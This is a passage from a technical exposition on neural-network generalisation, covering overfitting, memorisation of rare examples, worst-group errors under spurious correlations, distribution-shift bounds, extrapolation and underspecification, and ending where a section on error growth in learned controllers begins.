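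Caruana and colleagues fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 16, and none did well on both halves of the input range. Degree 6 fitted the left half well but underfitted the right. Degree 10 did better on the right, but it and the higher degrees overfitted the left.

They then trained networks with one hidden layer using backpropagation with ordinary gradient descent. Small networks underfitted. Larger ones, with up to 100 hidden units (about 300 weights), fitted both halves without significant overfitting on the left, despite having only 20 training points.

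The result depended on the optimiser. Conjugate gradient, which uses information about the curvature of the loss to choose its steps, reached a lower training error than backpropagation but overfitted significantly. When a network was large enough to fit the fast curve, conjugate gradient often made it overfit the slow one. Caruana and colleagues also found that backpropagation typically produced smaller weights, which may be why its solutions were smoother.

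Gradient descent does not always prevent overfitting in regions where data are sparse. In *Lessons in Neural Network Training*, Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1997) fitted 21 noisy points on a sine curve with a network of 151 weights and saw little overfitting. With only six points, even a network with three hidden units and 10 weights overfitted. Gradient descent also overfits badly in the neural shattering described earlier, in which each unit responds to only a few examples.

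Caruana and colleagues went on to test seven larger tasks:

- pronouncing English text
- computing the parity of 7 bits, and of 12 bits
- inverse kinematics for a robot arm, which means working out how to set the joints so that the arm reaches a given position
- two tasks of modelling sonar readings from a robot that wandered through corridors
- steering a car from camera images

Each training set had 100 to 1,000 examples, and the networks had 2 to 800 hidden units. The largest networks did worse than medium-sized ones only on the two sonar tasks and on steering, and the difference was so small that it took many runs to confirm. Making a network slightly too small usually did more harm than making it far too large.

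These figures depend on early stopping, which means using the network from the point in training when it did best on held-out data. During training on the pronunciation task, a network with 800 hidden units first came to resemble the best network with 10 units, then the best with 25, then the best with 50. Stopping it early therefore gave a function much like that of a smaller network. Small networks needed early stopping too, since some got considerably worse when trained too long.

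The seven tasks are good evidence that large networks can have low average error, but weaker evidence about how well they fit each region, because the comparison uses one error figure for each network. The direct evidence that backpropagation fits each region appropriately comes from the 20-point example.

### Slow patterns first

Networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones. This tendency, called spectral bias, can be explained using just two neighbouring training inputs.

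If the inputs are close together, a step that corrects the output on one also changes the output on the other, by nearly as much. Call this ratio c, and let r₁ and r₂ be the current errors on the two inputs. With squared loss and a step size of η, in suitable units, one step gives

r₁ → r₁ − η(r₁ + cr₂) and r₂ → r₂ − η(r₂ + cr₁).

Adding and subtracting these equations shows that each step multiplies r₁ + r₂ by 1 − η(1 + c) and r₁ − r₂ by 1 − η(1 − c). If c = 0.99 and η = 0.1, the sum halves in about 3 steps, but the difference takes about 690.

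The sum reflects what the two labels have in common, a slowly varying pattern. The difference is a rapid change between neighbours, which may be real detail or label noise. The calculation treats c as constant, which is nearly true for very wide networks and only roughly true for others. Caruana and colleagues cite an experiment by Andreas Weigend that is consistent with this calculation, in which networks learned the main patterns in a problem one after another.

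The number of similar examples also affects how fast a network learns. If k training examples are nearly identical, they all push the weights in the same direction, so the network learns what they have in common about k times as fast as it would from one example. It therefore learns dense regions of the input sooner than sparse ones. Whenever training stops, the network may already have begun to fit noise in a dense region while still underfitting a sparse one.

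### Forgotten test examples

A network can get worse on some new inputs while its average accuracy rises. Stern, Corn and Weinshall (2025), in *Forget Me Not*, call this local overfitting and measure it with two quantities. For an epoch e in the middle of training, the forget fraction F is the share of test examples that the network classifies correctly at epoch e but wrongly at the end. The learned fraction L is the share that it classifies wrongly at epoch e but correctly at the end. Therefore

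final accuracy = accuracy at epoch e + L − F.

If mid-training accuracy is 80%, L is 7% and F is 3%, then final accuracy is 84%. A plot of accuracy over time shows only the 4-point improvement, although the network now fails on examples it used to get right, which make up 3% of the test set. Overfitting in the textbook sense occurs only when F is larger than L.

Stern and colleagues analyse forgetting in deep linear networks, in which each component of the weights approaches its final value at its own rate, quickly if the training inputs vary a lot in its direction. Suppose a fast weight soon reaches 1, while a slow weight starts at 0 and moves 0.1% of the remaining distance towards −2 at each step. A test example with the value 1 in both directions and the label +1 scores nearly 1 early on, but its score becomes negative after about 690 steps and ends at −1. The network has forgotten this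 example because of a pattern it learned late, though that pattern may still improve its accuracy on other inputs.

In experiments on standard image datasets without added label noise, every network forgot some test examples, even when test accuracy rose throughout training. Stern and colleagues compared three sizes of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, on ImageNet. Their final accuracy was nearly the same, but the forget fraction increased with network size. An earlier paper, *Relearning Forgotten Knowledge* (Stern and Weinshall, 2024), found that the fraction was also larger when a ResNet18 was trained on only 10% of CIFAR-100.

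When many training labels are wrong, test accuracy can rise, fall and rise again during training. This is a version of double descent that occurs over training time instead of model size. Most of the test examples that the network started getting right during the second rise were not the ones it had forgotten during the fall. A recovery in average accuracy therefore does not mean that the network has relearned the examples it forgot.

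Stern and colleagues use saved copies of the network, called checkpoints, to recover what it has forgotten. The method has four steps:

1. Find the checkpoint with the largest forget fraction on validation data.
2. Average its predicted probabilities with those of the checkpoints just before and after it.
3. Mix this average with the final network's probabilities, using the weight that works best on the validation data.
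4. Repeat with further checkpoints until accuracy stops improving.

The table shows the resulting test accuracy (%) on ImageNet. "Evenly spaced checkpoints" is a simpler method that ignores the forget fraction.

| Network | Final network | Evenly spaced checkpoints | Checkpoints chosen by forget fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, small | 83.21 | not given | 83.17 |
| ConvNeXt, base | 83.31 | not given | 83.57 |
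| ConvNeXt, large | 82.92 | 83.86 | 83.96 |
| ResNet50 | 75.74 | 75.72 | 76.52 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.16 | 79.11 | 80.34 |
| MaxViT-T | 82.51 | 83.78 | 83.81 |

The gain rises with the size of the ConvNeXt, as expected if larger networks forget more. Running several checkpoints takes a lot of compute, so Stern and colleagues also trained a single network of the original size to imitate the mixture. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78.9% to 80.3%, and from 50.0% to 63.4% when 40% of the labels were wrong.

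It is unclear how much of the gain comes from recovering forgotten examples, because averaging different classifiers often helps anyway. Averaging evenly spaced checkpoints did almost as well for two of the four networks with both results in the table. Averaging independently trained networks did even better on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, at 82.1%, but reached only 55.2% with 40% label noise.

A positive forget fraction could also come from random changes in borderline predictions. Stern and Weinshall argue against this explanation because the network had classified many of the forgotten examples correctly for much of training. The forget fraction counts the forgotten examples but does not show whether they form regions of similar inputs, as the term "local overfitting" suggests.

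### What an average can hide

Suppose a network makes errors on 1% of inputs in a region that contains 95% of the distribution, and on 40% of inputs in the rest. Its average error is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%.

Now suppose further training halves the error in the large region to 0.5% but raises it in the small region from 40% to 49%. The average falls slightly, to 2.925%, so a developer who chooses models by average error would prefer the further-trained network.

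An average error of 2.95% does not by itself rule out an error as high as 59% (2.95/5) in a region with 5% of the inputs.

### Rare cases that a network has to memorise

In rare regions, fitting a single example may be the best a learner can do. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) models each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles. The learner cannot predict a subpopulation's label well until it has seen an example from that subpopulation. In a long-tailed distribution, rare subpopulations together make up a substantial share of the data, so a training set contains many examples that are the only one from their subpopulation.

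For instance, suppose there are 50,000 training examples, 1,000 rare subpopulations that each make up 1 in 50,000 inputs, and 100,000 extremely rare ones that each make up 1 in 5 million. About 370 of the rare subpopulations and 990 of the extremely rare ones will appear exactly once in the training set. Labelling the 370 correctly reduces the error on new inputs by about 0.74 percentage points, compared with only 0.02 for the 990. But a single example doesn't show which type of subpopulation it comes from, so the learner has to fit both types to get the larger reduction.

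Feldman proves that, on average over problems of this kind, a learner's error exceeds the lowest possible error by at least τ₁ times the expected number of single examples it does not fit, where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)].

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation and n is the number of training examples. The chance that a subpopulation appears exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)^(n−1), so τ₁ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear once.

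Feldman calculates τ₁ for 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and each of these that a learner doesn't fit adds at least about 0.47/n to its error. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses the labels of these examples gets 90% of them wrong, which adds 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points, to an optimal error of about 15%.

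This is consistent with the earlier evidence that fitting wrong labels does harm. If a mislabelled example has many correctly labelled neighbours, the learner can infer the right label from them and should ignore the wrong one. If it has no neighbours, the observed label is the best guess as long as it is more likely to be right than any other. Feldman also assumes that fitting one example improves predictions on others from the same subpopulation, and points out that limits on memorisation, such as strong regularisation, can therefore reduce accuracy more for rare groups than for common ones.

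Feldman defines the memorisation of a training example as the probability that the trained network classifies it correctly, minus the same probability after training without that example. To test the theory, Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated a version of this by training 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet. About 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random 32% of the images lowered it by 2.6. The memorised images were thus at least as useful as typical ones, even though some were outliers or mislabelled.

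Feldman and Zhang also looked for test images that depended strongly on particular memorised training images. They found 1,462, or 2.9% of the test set, and 1,298 of those depended on only one training image. In most cases, the two images looked clearly alike. This tests the theory more directly, because the theory predicts that some rare test cases will depend on a single example. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) extended the removal experiment to three language tasks, and removing the most memorised examples again did markedly more harm than removing random ones.

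A more recent experiment, reported in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026), showed both benefits and drawbacks. The researchers gave each training image an arbitrary extra label and trained an additional output layer to predict it from the network's internal features. The layer can predict these labels only if the features identify individual images. They then penalised the rest of the network when the extra layer succeeded.

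On the full ImageNet training set, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. It lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 and did not help on small subsets of ImageNet. On a version of ImageNet with few images in some classes, the network could no longer predict those classes correctly. Becker and colleagues suggest that memorisation is useful where data are too scarce to show what the members of a class have in common. However, the penalty moved some memorisation to earlier layers instead of removing it, so the experiment does not show how the network would perform without memorisation.

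### Groups that a network fits and still fails

Memorising a rare example helps only if it improves predictions on similar inputs, and often it does not. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) studied three data sets in which a misleading clue usually agrees with the label. In Waterbirds, most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, which is rare among the men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" often indicate a contradiction.

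They divided each data set into groups by label and clue, and measured accuracy in the group where the network did worst. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 4,795 | 162,770 | 206,175 |
| Examples in the smallest group | 56 | 1,387 | 1,521 |
| Ordinary training: average, test | 97.3 | 94.8 | 82.5 |
| Ordinary training: worst group, training | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
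| Ordinary training: worst group, test | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Ordinary training, stopped early: worst group, test | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, stopped early: worst group, test | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

With ordinary training, the networks fitted every group almost perfectly, so their failures on the worst group are overfitting. Stopping training early made the same network underfit the worst group instead. On Waterbirds, it classified only 7.1% of that group's training examples correctly, while average test accuracy was still 93.8%. A strong penalty on large weights had a similar effect.

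Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the average loss in whichever group currently has the highest loss. This makes little difference if the network can reach nearly zero loss on every group. On CelebA, group DRO without extra regularisation left worst-group test accuracy at 41.1%. It works much better with early stopping or a strong penalty, because the network then cannot fit everything, and improving accuracy on rare groups lowers it somewhat on common ones. Average accuracy was 1 to 4 points lower than with ordinary training to convergence.

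Even then, the generalisation gap varied between groups. On Waterbirds with a strong penalty, it was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant they tune. This makes training concentrate more on small groups. The largest group has at most about 85 times as many examples as the smallest, so if the gap scaled with 1/√n_g, the two gaps would differ by a factor of at most about 9. They differed by a factor of about 15, so group size may not be the only reason.

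### Whether larger networks do more harm

In the follow-up *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied the size of the network while giving each group the same total weight in the loss. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. The error rose above 60% for networks large enough to fit all the training data, although their average error was lower.

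Their explanation is that large networks tend to learn solutions that require memorising few examples. Suppose the background gives the right label for 950 of 1,000 training images, while a noisy view of the bird gives it for 900. A network that uses the background has to memorise 50 exceptions, compared with 100 if it uses the bird. If it learns to use the background, it fits all the training data but misclassifies nearly every new bird on an unusual background. A small network cannot memorise the exceptions, so once they have extra weight in the loss, it has to use the bird.

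Simulations supported this account, since larger models no longer harmed the worst group when the groups were the same size or when the misleading clue carried no signal. The account also suggests discarding examples from common groups instead of giving more weight to those from rare groups. A large network trained on less than 5% of the data, with the groups balanced, did about as well as a small one trained on all of it, both on average and on the worst group.

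Later work limits the conclusion about size. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reports that larger image and language networks did no worse on the worst group when trained in the ordinary way, without extra weight for rare groups. Among pretrained networks, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. This is compatible with the results of Sagawa and colleagues, who had also found that ordinary training gave poor worst-group accuracy at every size. Better worst-group accuracy need not mean a smaller difference between groups, however. *AGRO* (2022) reports that larger and better pretrained models improved both average and worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, but the gap between the two stayed the same.

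A network can also misclassify a rare group without memorising anything. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies inputs of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is minus the product of the first two numbers, so neither predicts it alone. The third number equals the label except in a small share of cases, which form the rare group. The paper proves that SGD on a network with one hidden layer learns the third number first. The network soon classifies the examples where the third number equals the label by a wide margin, so they contribute little to the gradient, which slows the learning of the product. As d grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the common group and to 0% on the rare one.

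Every batch in this theorem is new, so reusing training examples does not cause the failure. The network has used about as much data as it would need to learn the product if the shortcut were absent. The proof requires λ to shrink as d grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when λ is fixed, the network eventually learns the product too.

### Finding and testing the small regions

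Remedies for rare-group errors work well on standard data sets if someone has labelled the groups. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer of the network on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. According to results collected in *SAGE* (2026), it reaches a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that the method can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to misleading clues.

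Another method, Just Train Twice, trains a first network, then trains again with extra weight on the examples that the first network misclassified. The second round of training needs no group labels, but developers normally choose the settings using validation data that has them. *SAGE* reports a worst-group accuracy on CelebA of 81.1% with these validation labels and 40.6% without them, which is no better than Sagawa and colleagues got with ordinary training.

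Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested several remedies with little data and very small rare groups, as is common in medicine. An automatic tool for finding the groups had trouble with complex features and severe imbalance. The validation sets contained so few examples from the rare groups that choosing between models was unreliable.

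The held-out bound given earlier shows how large this problem is. A random test set of 4,000 examples contains about 200 from a region that makes up 5% of the distribution. At 95% confidence, the margin for the average error is 1.9 percentage points, but for the region alone it is

√(ln 20 / (2 × 200)) ≈ 0.087,

or 8.7 points. If the network makes errors on 40% of these 200 cases, the bound guarantees only that its true error rate in the region is below about 49%. Even if it makes no errors at all on them, exact binomial probabilities guarantee only an error rate below 1.5%.

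Reducing the region's margin to 1.2 points takes 10,000 test cases from it, or about 200,000 random ones. Collecting cases directly from the region therefore takes far fewer, but it requires knowing in advance which inputs belong to the region. Checking 20 regions at once, with 200 cases each, widens the margin to 12.2 points. If someone picks a region because the network did badly there in a test, they need new test cases for a fair estimate.

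## Why a guarantee lapses when the inputs change

The training and test sets contain at least a few cases from a rare region of the input space. In use, a network may also receive inputs from regions with no cases in either set, and data from elsewhere cannot determine the right answers there.

Suppose all training inputs lie between 0 and 3, and every target equals its input. The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = |x| both have zero error on these data and on any test set from the same range, however large. At x = −2, f gives −2 and g gives 2, so any prediction is at least 2 away from one of these values. Without a further assumption, therefore, nobody can guarantee a smaller error. Assuming that the true function is linear would rule out g, but data between 0 and 3 cannot test this assumption.

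D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give a more realistic example. A standard model of an epidemic has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days a person stays infectious, T. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/T, and early case counts determine only this difference. The difference is 0.1 per day both when β = 0.6 and T = 2 and when β = 0.15 and T = 20. The share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln βT)/(βT), which is 1.5% in the first case and 30% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of T.

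### Which guarantees survive which changes

If only the frequencies of familiar inputs change, guarantees become weaker but do not lapse. Let B be the largest factor by which any kind of input becomes more common. As long as the right answers stay the same, R′(w) ≤ B·R(w), because each kind of input contributes at most B times as much to the average loss as before. Suppose night driving makes up 5% of the training distribution and 20% of the driving in use. B is then 4, so a guaranteed error rate of at most 2% becomes one of at most 8%. Separate test results for day and night allow a closer estimate. If the error rates are 1% by day and 21% at night, the average rises from 2% to 5%. The same calculation works if the frequencies of the classes change, provided that the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same.

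If some inputs are entirely new, B is infinite and the bound is vacuous. The only guarantees left for those inputs are properties proven for every possible input, such as a limit on how fast the network's output can change. A controller's own actions can produce new inputs.

The right answer for a given input can also change, for example when a road gets a new speed limit but looks the same on camera. Guarantees about error then lapse even for familiar inputs. Guarantees that do not involve the right answer still hold, such as Bazinet and colleagues' bound on how often a network and its rounded version disagree.

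Any of these changes does limited harm if it affects few cases. If 95% of cases in use still come from D and the other 5% could be anything, the error rate is at most 0.95 R(w) + 0.05.

### The domain-adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that covers all of these changes at once. It applies to classifiers with two possible answers. For every classifier h in a class H,

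R′(h) ≤ R(h) + ½d(D, D′) + λ.

- R(h) is the error rate on the training distribution. A held-out test set gives a good estimate.
- d(D, D′) measures how different the inputs are. Take two classifiers in H and compare how often they disagree on inputs from D with how often they disagree on inputs from D′. The largest difference for any pair is ½d. Estimating it requires inputs from both distributions but no labels.
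- λ is the lowest value of R(h) + R′(h) that a single classifier in H can reach. It is small if some classifier works well in both settings. Nobody can estimate it without labels from the new setting.

To prove the bound, let h\* be the classifier that attains λ. On the new distribution, h is wrong only if h\* is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most ½d higher than on D. On D, they disagree only if one of them is wrong, which happens at most R(h) + R(h\*) of the time. Adding these terms gives the bound.

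Estimating λ requires labels. Suppose the inputs stay the same but the right answer reverses for 30% of them. Then d is zero, and unlabelled inputs don't reveal the change. But every classifier is wrong about each of those inputs in one setting or the other, so λ is at least 30%.

The divergence term, ½d, can make the bound vacuous for large networks. It equals 1 if H contains two classifiers that agree on all inputs from D and disagree on all inputs from D′. A class of networks flexible enough to fit any labels contains such a pair whenever the two sets of inputs do not overlap. Estimating d from samples also adds an error term that grows with the VC dimension of H. With 50,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution and 95% confidence, this term is 29 percentage points even for linear classifiers with ten input features.

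### Straight lines beyond the data

A trained network produces an output for every input, including new ones. In a ReLU network with one input variable, each hidden unit in the first layer computes a function that is straight except for one kink. A network with one hidden layer adds up weighted copies of these functions, so beyond its last kink it continues in a straight line.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied how soon this happens. They proved that along any direction from the origin, the slope comes within ε of a constant at a distance of order 1/ε. The theorem assumes squared loss and an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, trained in infinitesimal steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line fitted the predictions outside the training range almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.99. (R²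 is the share of the variation that the line accounts for.)

ReLU networks cannot extrapolate most curved functions correctly beyond their training range, but they can learn a linear function everywhere if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. When Xu and colleagues restricted some inputs to one sign, or held one constant, errors outside the training range were much larger. The functions x and |x| are equal for positive inputs, and a ReLU network can compute |x| with two units, so training only on positive inputs does not determine what the network does with negative ones.

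*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) measured errors both inside and outside the training range. A network with 12 hidden units, trained to turn an angle into the corresponding point on a circle of radius 1, produced a 12-cornered polygon whose radius was wrong by up to 0.08. A network with ten units, trained on x² between −1 and 4, was off by up to 0.27 within that range. Joining two points on a curve with a straight line leaves an error of up to f″h²/8, where h is the distance between them and f″ is the second derivative. Shorter lines therefore reduce the error but never remove it completely.

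More training data improve the placement of a network's kinks. On x² between −3 and 3, going from 5 to 150 training points cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052, although the number of kinks in use only rose from 10 to 12. But data from this range do not determine how the network should bend outside it. At x = 3 the curve has height 9 and slope 6, so a ReLU network continues at roughly 6x − 9, which gives about 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. A network with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, also failed outside the range, returning about 1,100 at x = 200 instead of 40,000. A network with sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

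On |x|, by contrast, a ReLU network extrapolated with essentially no error, provided the training range included the kink at zero. Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its internal computation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. That is plausible for inputs at any distance from the training data, but too strict for small shifts, where a good approximation may be enough. The GELU network, for example, stayed fairly close to x² between 3 and 6. Rocha and colleagues also limit their claim about growing errors to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers. On unfamiliar data, the predictions of networks with high-dimensional inputs often drift instead towards the constant answer that would have had the lowest average training loss.

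### Equal test scores, different behaviour

If the training data do not determine how a network behaves under a shift, that behaviour may depend on details of training that have no effect on the test score. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. They trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, then stress-tested them on altered versions of the test images and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. They ran the same tests on 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images, varying only the final stage of training. The table shows average accuracy (%), with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

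| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies differed in accuracy more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images was little or no help in predicting which copies would do better on the altered ones, so a developer could not have identified the better copies with the usual test set.

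Underspecification differs from failures caused by a misleading clue in the training data. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they consider cancerous, and a network trained on such photographs does well on similar ones by detecting the ink. Retraining with another seed would not help, because relying on the ink reduces training error whatever the seed. With underspecification, some of the networks trained from different seeds may behave well, but ordinary training and testing do not favour them.

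Language models can vary even more. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times with different random seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, but accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on cases such as recognising that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the copies that handled such cases well and those that failed lay in separate basins of the loss landscape, so the seed had led training to different kinds of minima.

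### When accuracy carries over

Accuracy after a shift is often much more predictable than these results suggest. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested thousands of models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers, before and after various shifts. They plotted accuracy after each shift against accuracy before it, rescaling both axes with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For many shifts, the models lay almost exactly on a straight line. R² was 0.997 for 1,060 models tested on a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, 0.996 for a new version of ImageNet and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Changing the model size, length of training or amount of training data moved models along the line but not away from it.

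The models usually lost accuracy, so the line lay below the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal. Bounds like the one from Ben-David and colleagues cannot explain this pattern, because they only limit how far a model can be from the diagonal.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple explanation. Suppose the two classes are equally common, and their inputs are Gaussian with means μ and −μ and standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ of length 1 then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ/σ). Now let the shift replace μ with αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and σ with γσ. Substituting these values gives

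Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) θ·Δ.

A random direction in d dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so θ·Δ is of order 1/√d. If d is large, the last term is close to zero and all linear classifiers lie near the same line. With a slope of 0.7, a classifier's accuracy drops from 95% to 87.5%, or from 99% to 94.8%.

Miller and colleagues' result is compatible with underspecification. They compared models with widely different accuracies, so a small scatter around the line hardly affects R². D'Amour and colleagues compared networks with nearly equal accuracy, so the differences they measured were the scatter itself. The kind of shift also matters, since their ResNet-50 copies differed by only 0.2 points on ObjectNet.

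The line helps in choosing between models, since the best one before the shift is probably among the best after it. But finding its slope requires labelled examples from the new setting, so it does not replace a test there.

### Where the line fails

The explanation assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifier, and that the variance of the inputs changes by the same factor in every direction. Adding equally strong noise to every pixel violates the second assumption, because natural images vary much more in some directions than in others. R² was 0.44 for CIFAR-10 images with such noise, but rose to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images.

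The line also failed to predict how accurately models detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. Strong data augmentation reduced this variation but did not remove it.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that when training data contain label noise and many irrelevant features, models with higher accuracy before a shift can have lower accuracy after it. The earlier example of benign overfitting in regression suggests how this can happen. Fitting the noise added only 1% of the noise variance to the error, because the inputs had a variance of 0.0001 in each minor direction. If that input variance rises to 0.01 in use, the added error becomes 100 times larger and equals the full noise variance.

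A linear relationship between accuracy before and after a shift in the inputs can also result from averaging over very different cases. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from several collections and tested them on another. Across models, the correlation between accuracy before and after the shift was 0.86. They then searched for a large set of test images on which the correlation was negative, and found 55,000 images, 77% of the total, with a correlation of −0.60. They measured this correlation on models not used in the search, and randomly chosen sets of images kept a strong positive correlation. On some other benchmarks, the largest set with a clearly negative correlation was much smaller, at 6% of the images in one case.

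The choice of benchmarks may also make the line look more universal than it is. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* reports that most leading benchmarks lack shifts that make misleading clues harmful. Good results on these benchmarks are weak evidence about settings where such a clue stops working.

### Scale and pretraining

Larger models usually do better after a shift, but mostly because they do better in general. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared language models' loss on general text with their loss on tests of knowledge and reasoning, using more than 6,000 saved checkpoints. The two losses followed a smooth curve. Model size and optimiser settings had little or no effect on its shape, and even replacing a transformer with a different architecture changed it only slightly. Changing the pretraining data,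 however, moved the whole curve. Two models trained on the same data to the same loss should therefore do about equally well on these tests. Because the losses are averages, this does not rule out differences like those between the BERT copies.

More training data also helps image models only to a limited extent. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models on masked, corrupted and restyled pictures. The models had been trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, ten times as much training data was associated with a 3.2% lower failure rate, and a tenfold increase in model size with a 13.4% lower one. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more. In document search, *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025)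 found that performance on unfamiliar data improved steadily with model size, but more slowly than ordinary performance.

Pretraining on other data helps most if it covers what the new setting requires. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned were more accurate both before and after a shift. On CIFAR-10 and satellite images, their accuracies before and after the shift fell on the same line as those of networks trained from scratch, but on photographs from wildlife cameras in new places they fell on a different line. One possible reason is that ImageNet shows animals from many angles, while each wildlife camera has a fixed view. Pretraining did not remove underspecification, since the BiT copies still varied on altered images.

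*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) compared nine pretrained models that make predictions from tables. It measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. AUC fell by between 0.003 and 0.060 after a distribution shift, and the size of the drop depended more on the data set than on the kind of pretraining. Models that the study classed as pretrained on real data had higher AUC than those pretrained on synthetic data, but their drops were no smaller.

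Loza and colleagues attribute the drop in AUC on the home-equity loan data set to a change in how common each class is. That change alone cannot affect the AUC of a fixed model, because AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random case from one class above a random case from the other. Either the inputs within each class also changed, or the drop is due to chance, which is possible because the test set from the original distribution had only 278 cases.

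## How small errors grow when a network controls a system

A network that steers a car or moves a robot arm works in a closed loop, so a small error can lead to inputs on which it makes larger errors.

The state of such a system is the information that, together with the next action, determines what happens next. For a car, it includes position, heading and speed. A policy is a rule that maps each state, or an observation of it such as a camera image, to an action. Imitation learning trains a policy on recordings of an expert, which may be a person or another program. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, uses the recorded states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels, and minimises the training loss in the usual way.

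### A controller with low loss that fails

Suppose the state is a single number x, the action is a number u, and the system (engineers call it the plant) moves at each step to

x′ = 1.2x + u.

Without control, x grows by 20% per step. An expert that applies u = −0.7x makes the update x′ = 0.5x, so any deviation from zero halves at each step.

A network learns from demonstrations in which x lies between −1 and 1, and in that range its output is within 0.05 of the expert's. The state then follows x′ = 0.5x + d, where |d| ≤ 0.05. The effect of each error halves at every later step, so together the errors shift x by at most 0.05 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 0.1. x therefore settles within 0.1 of zero.

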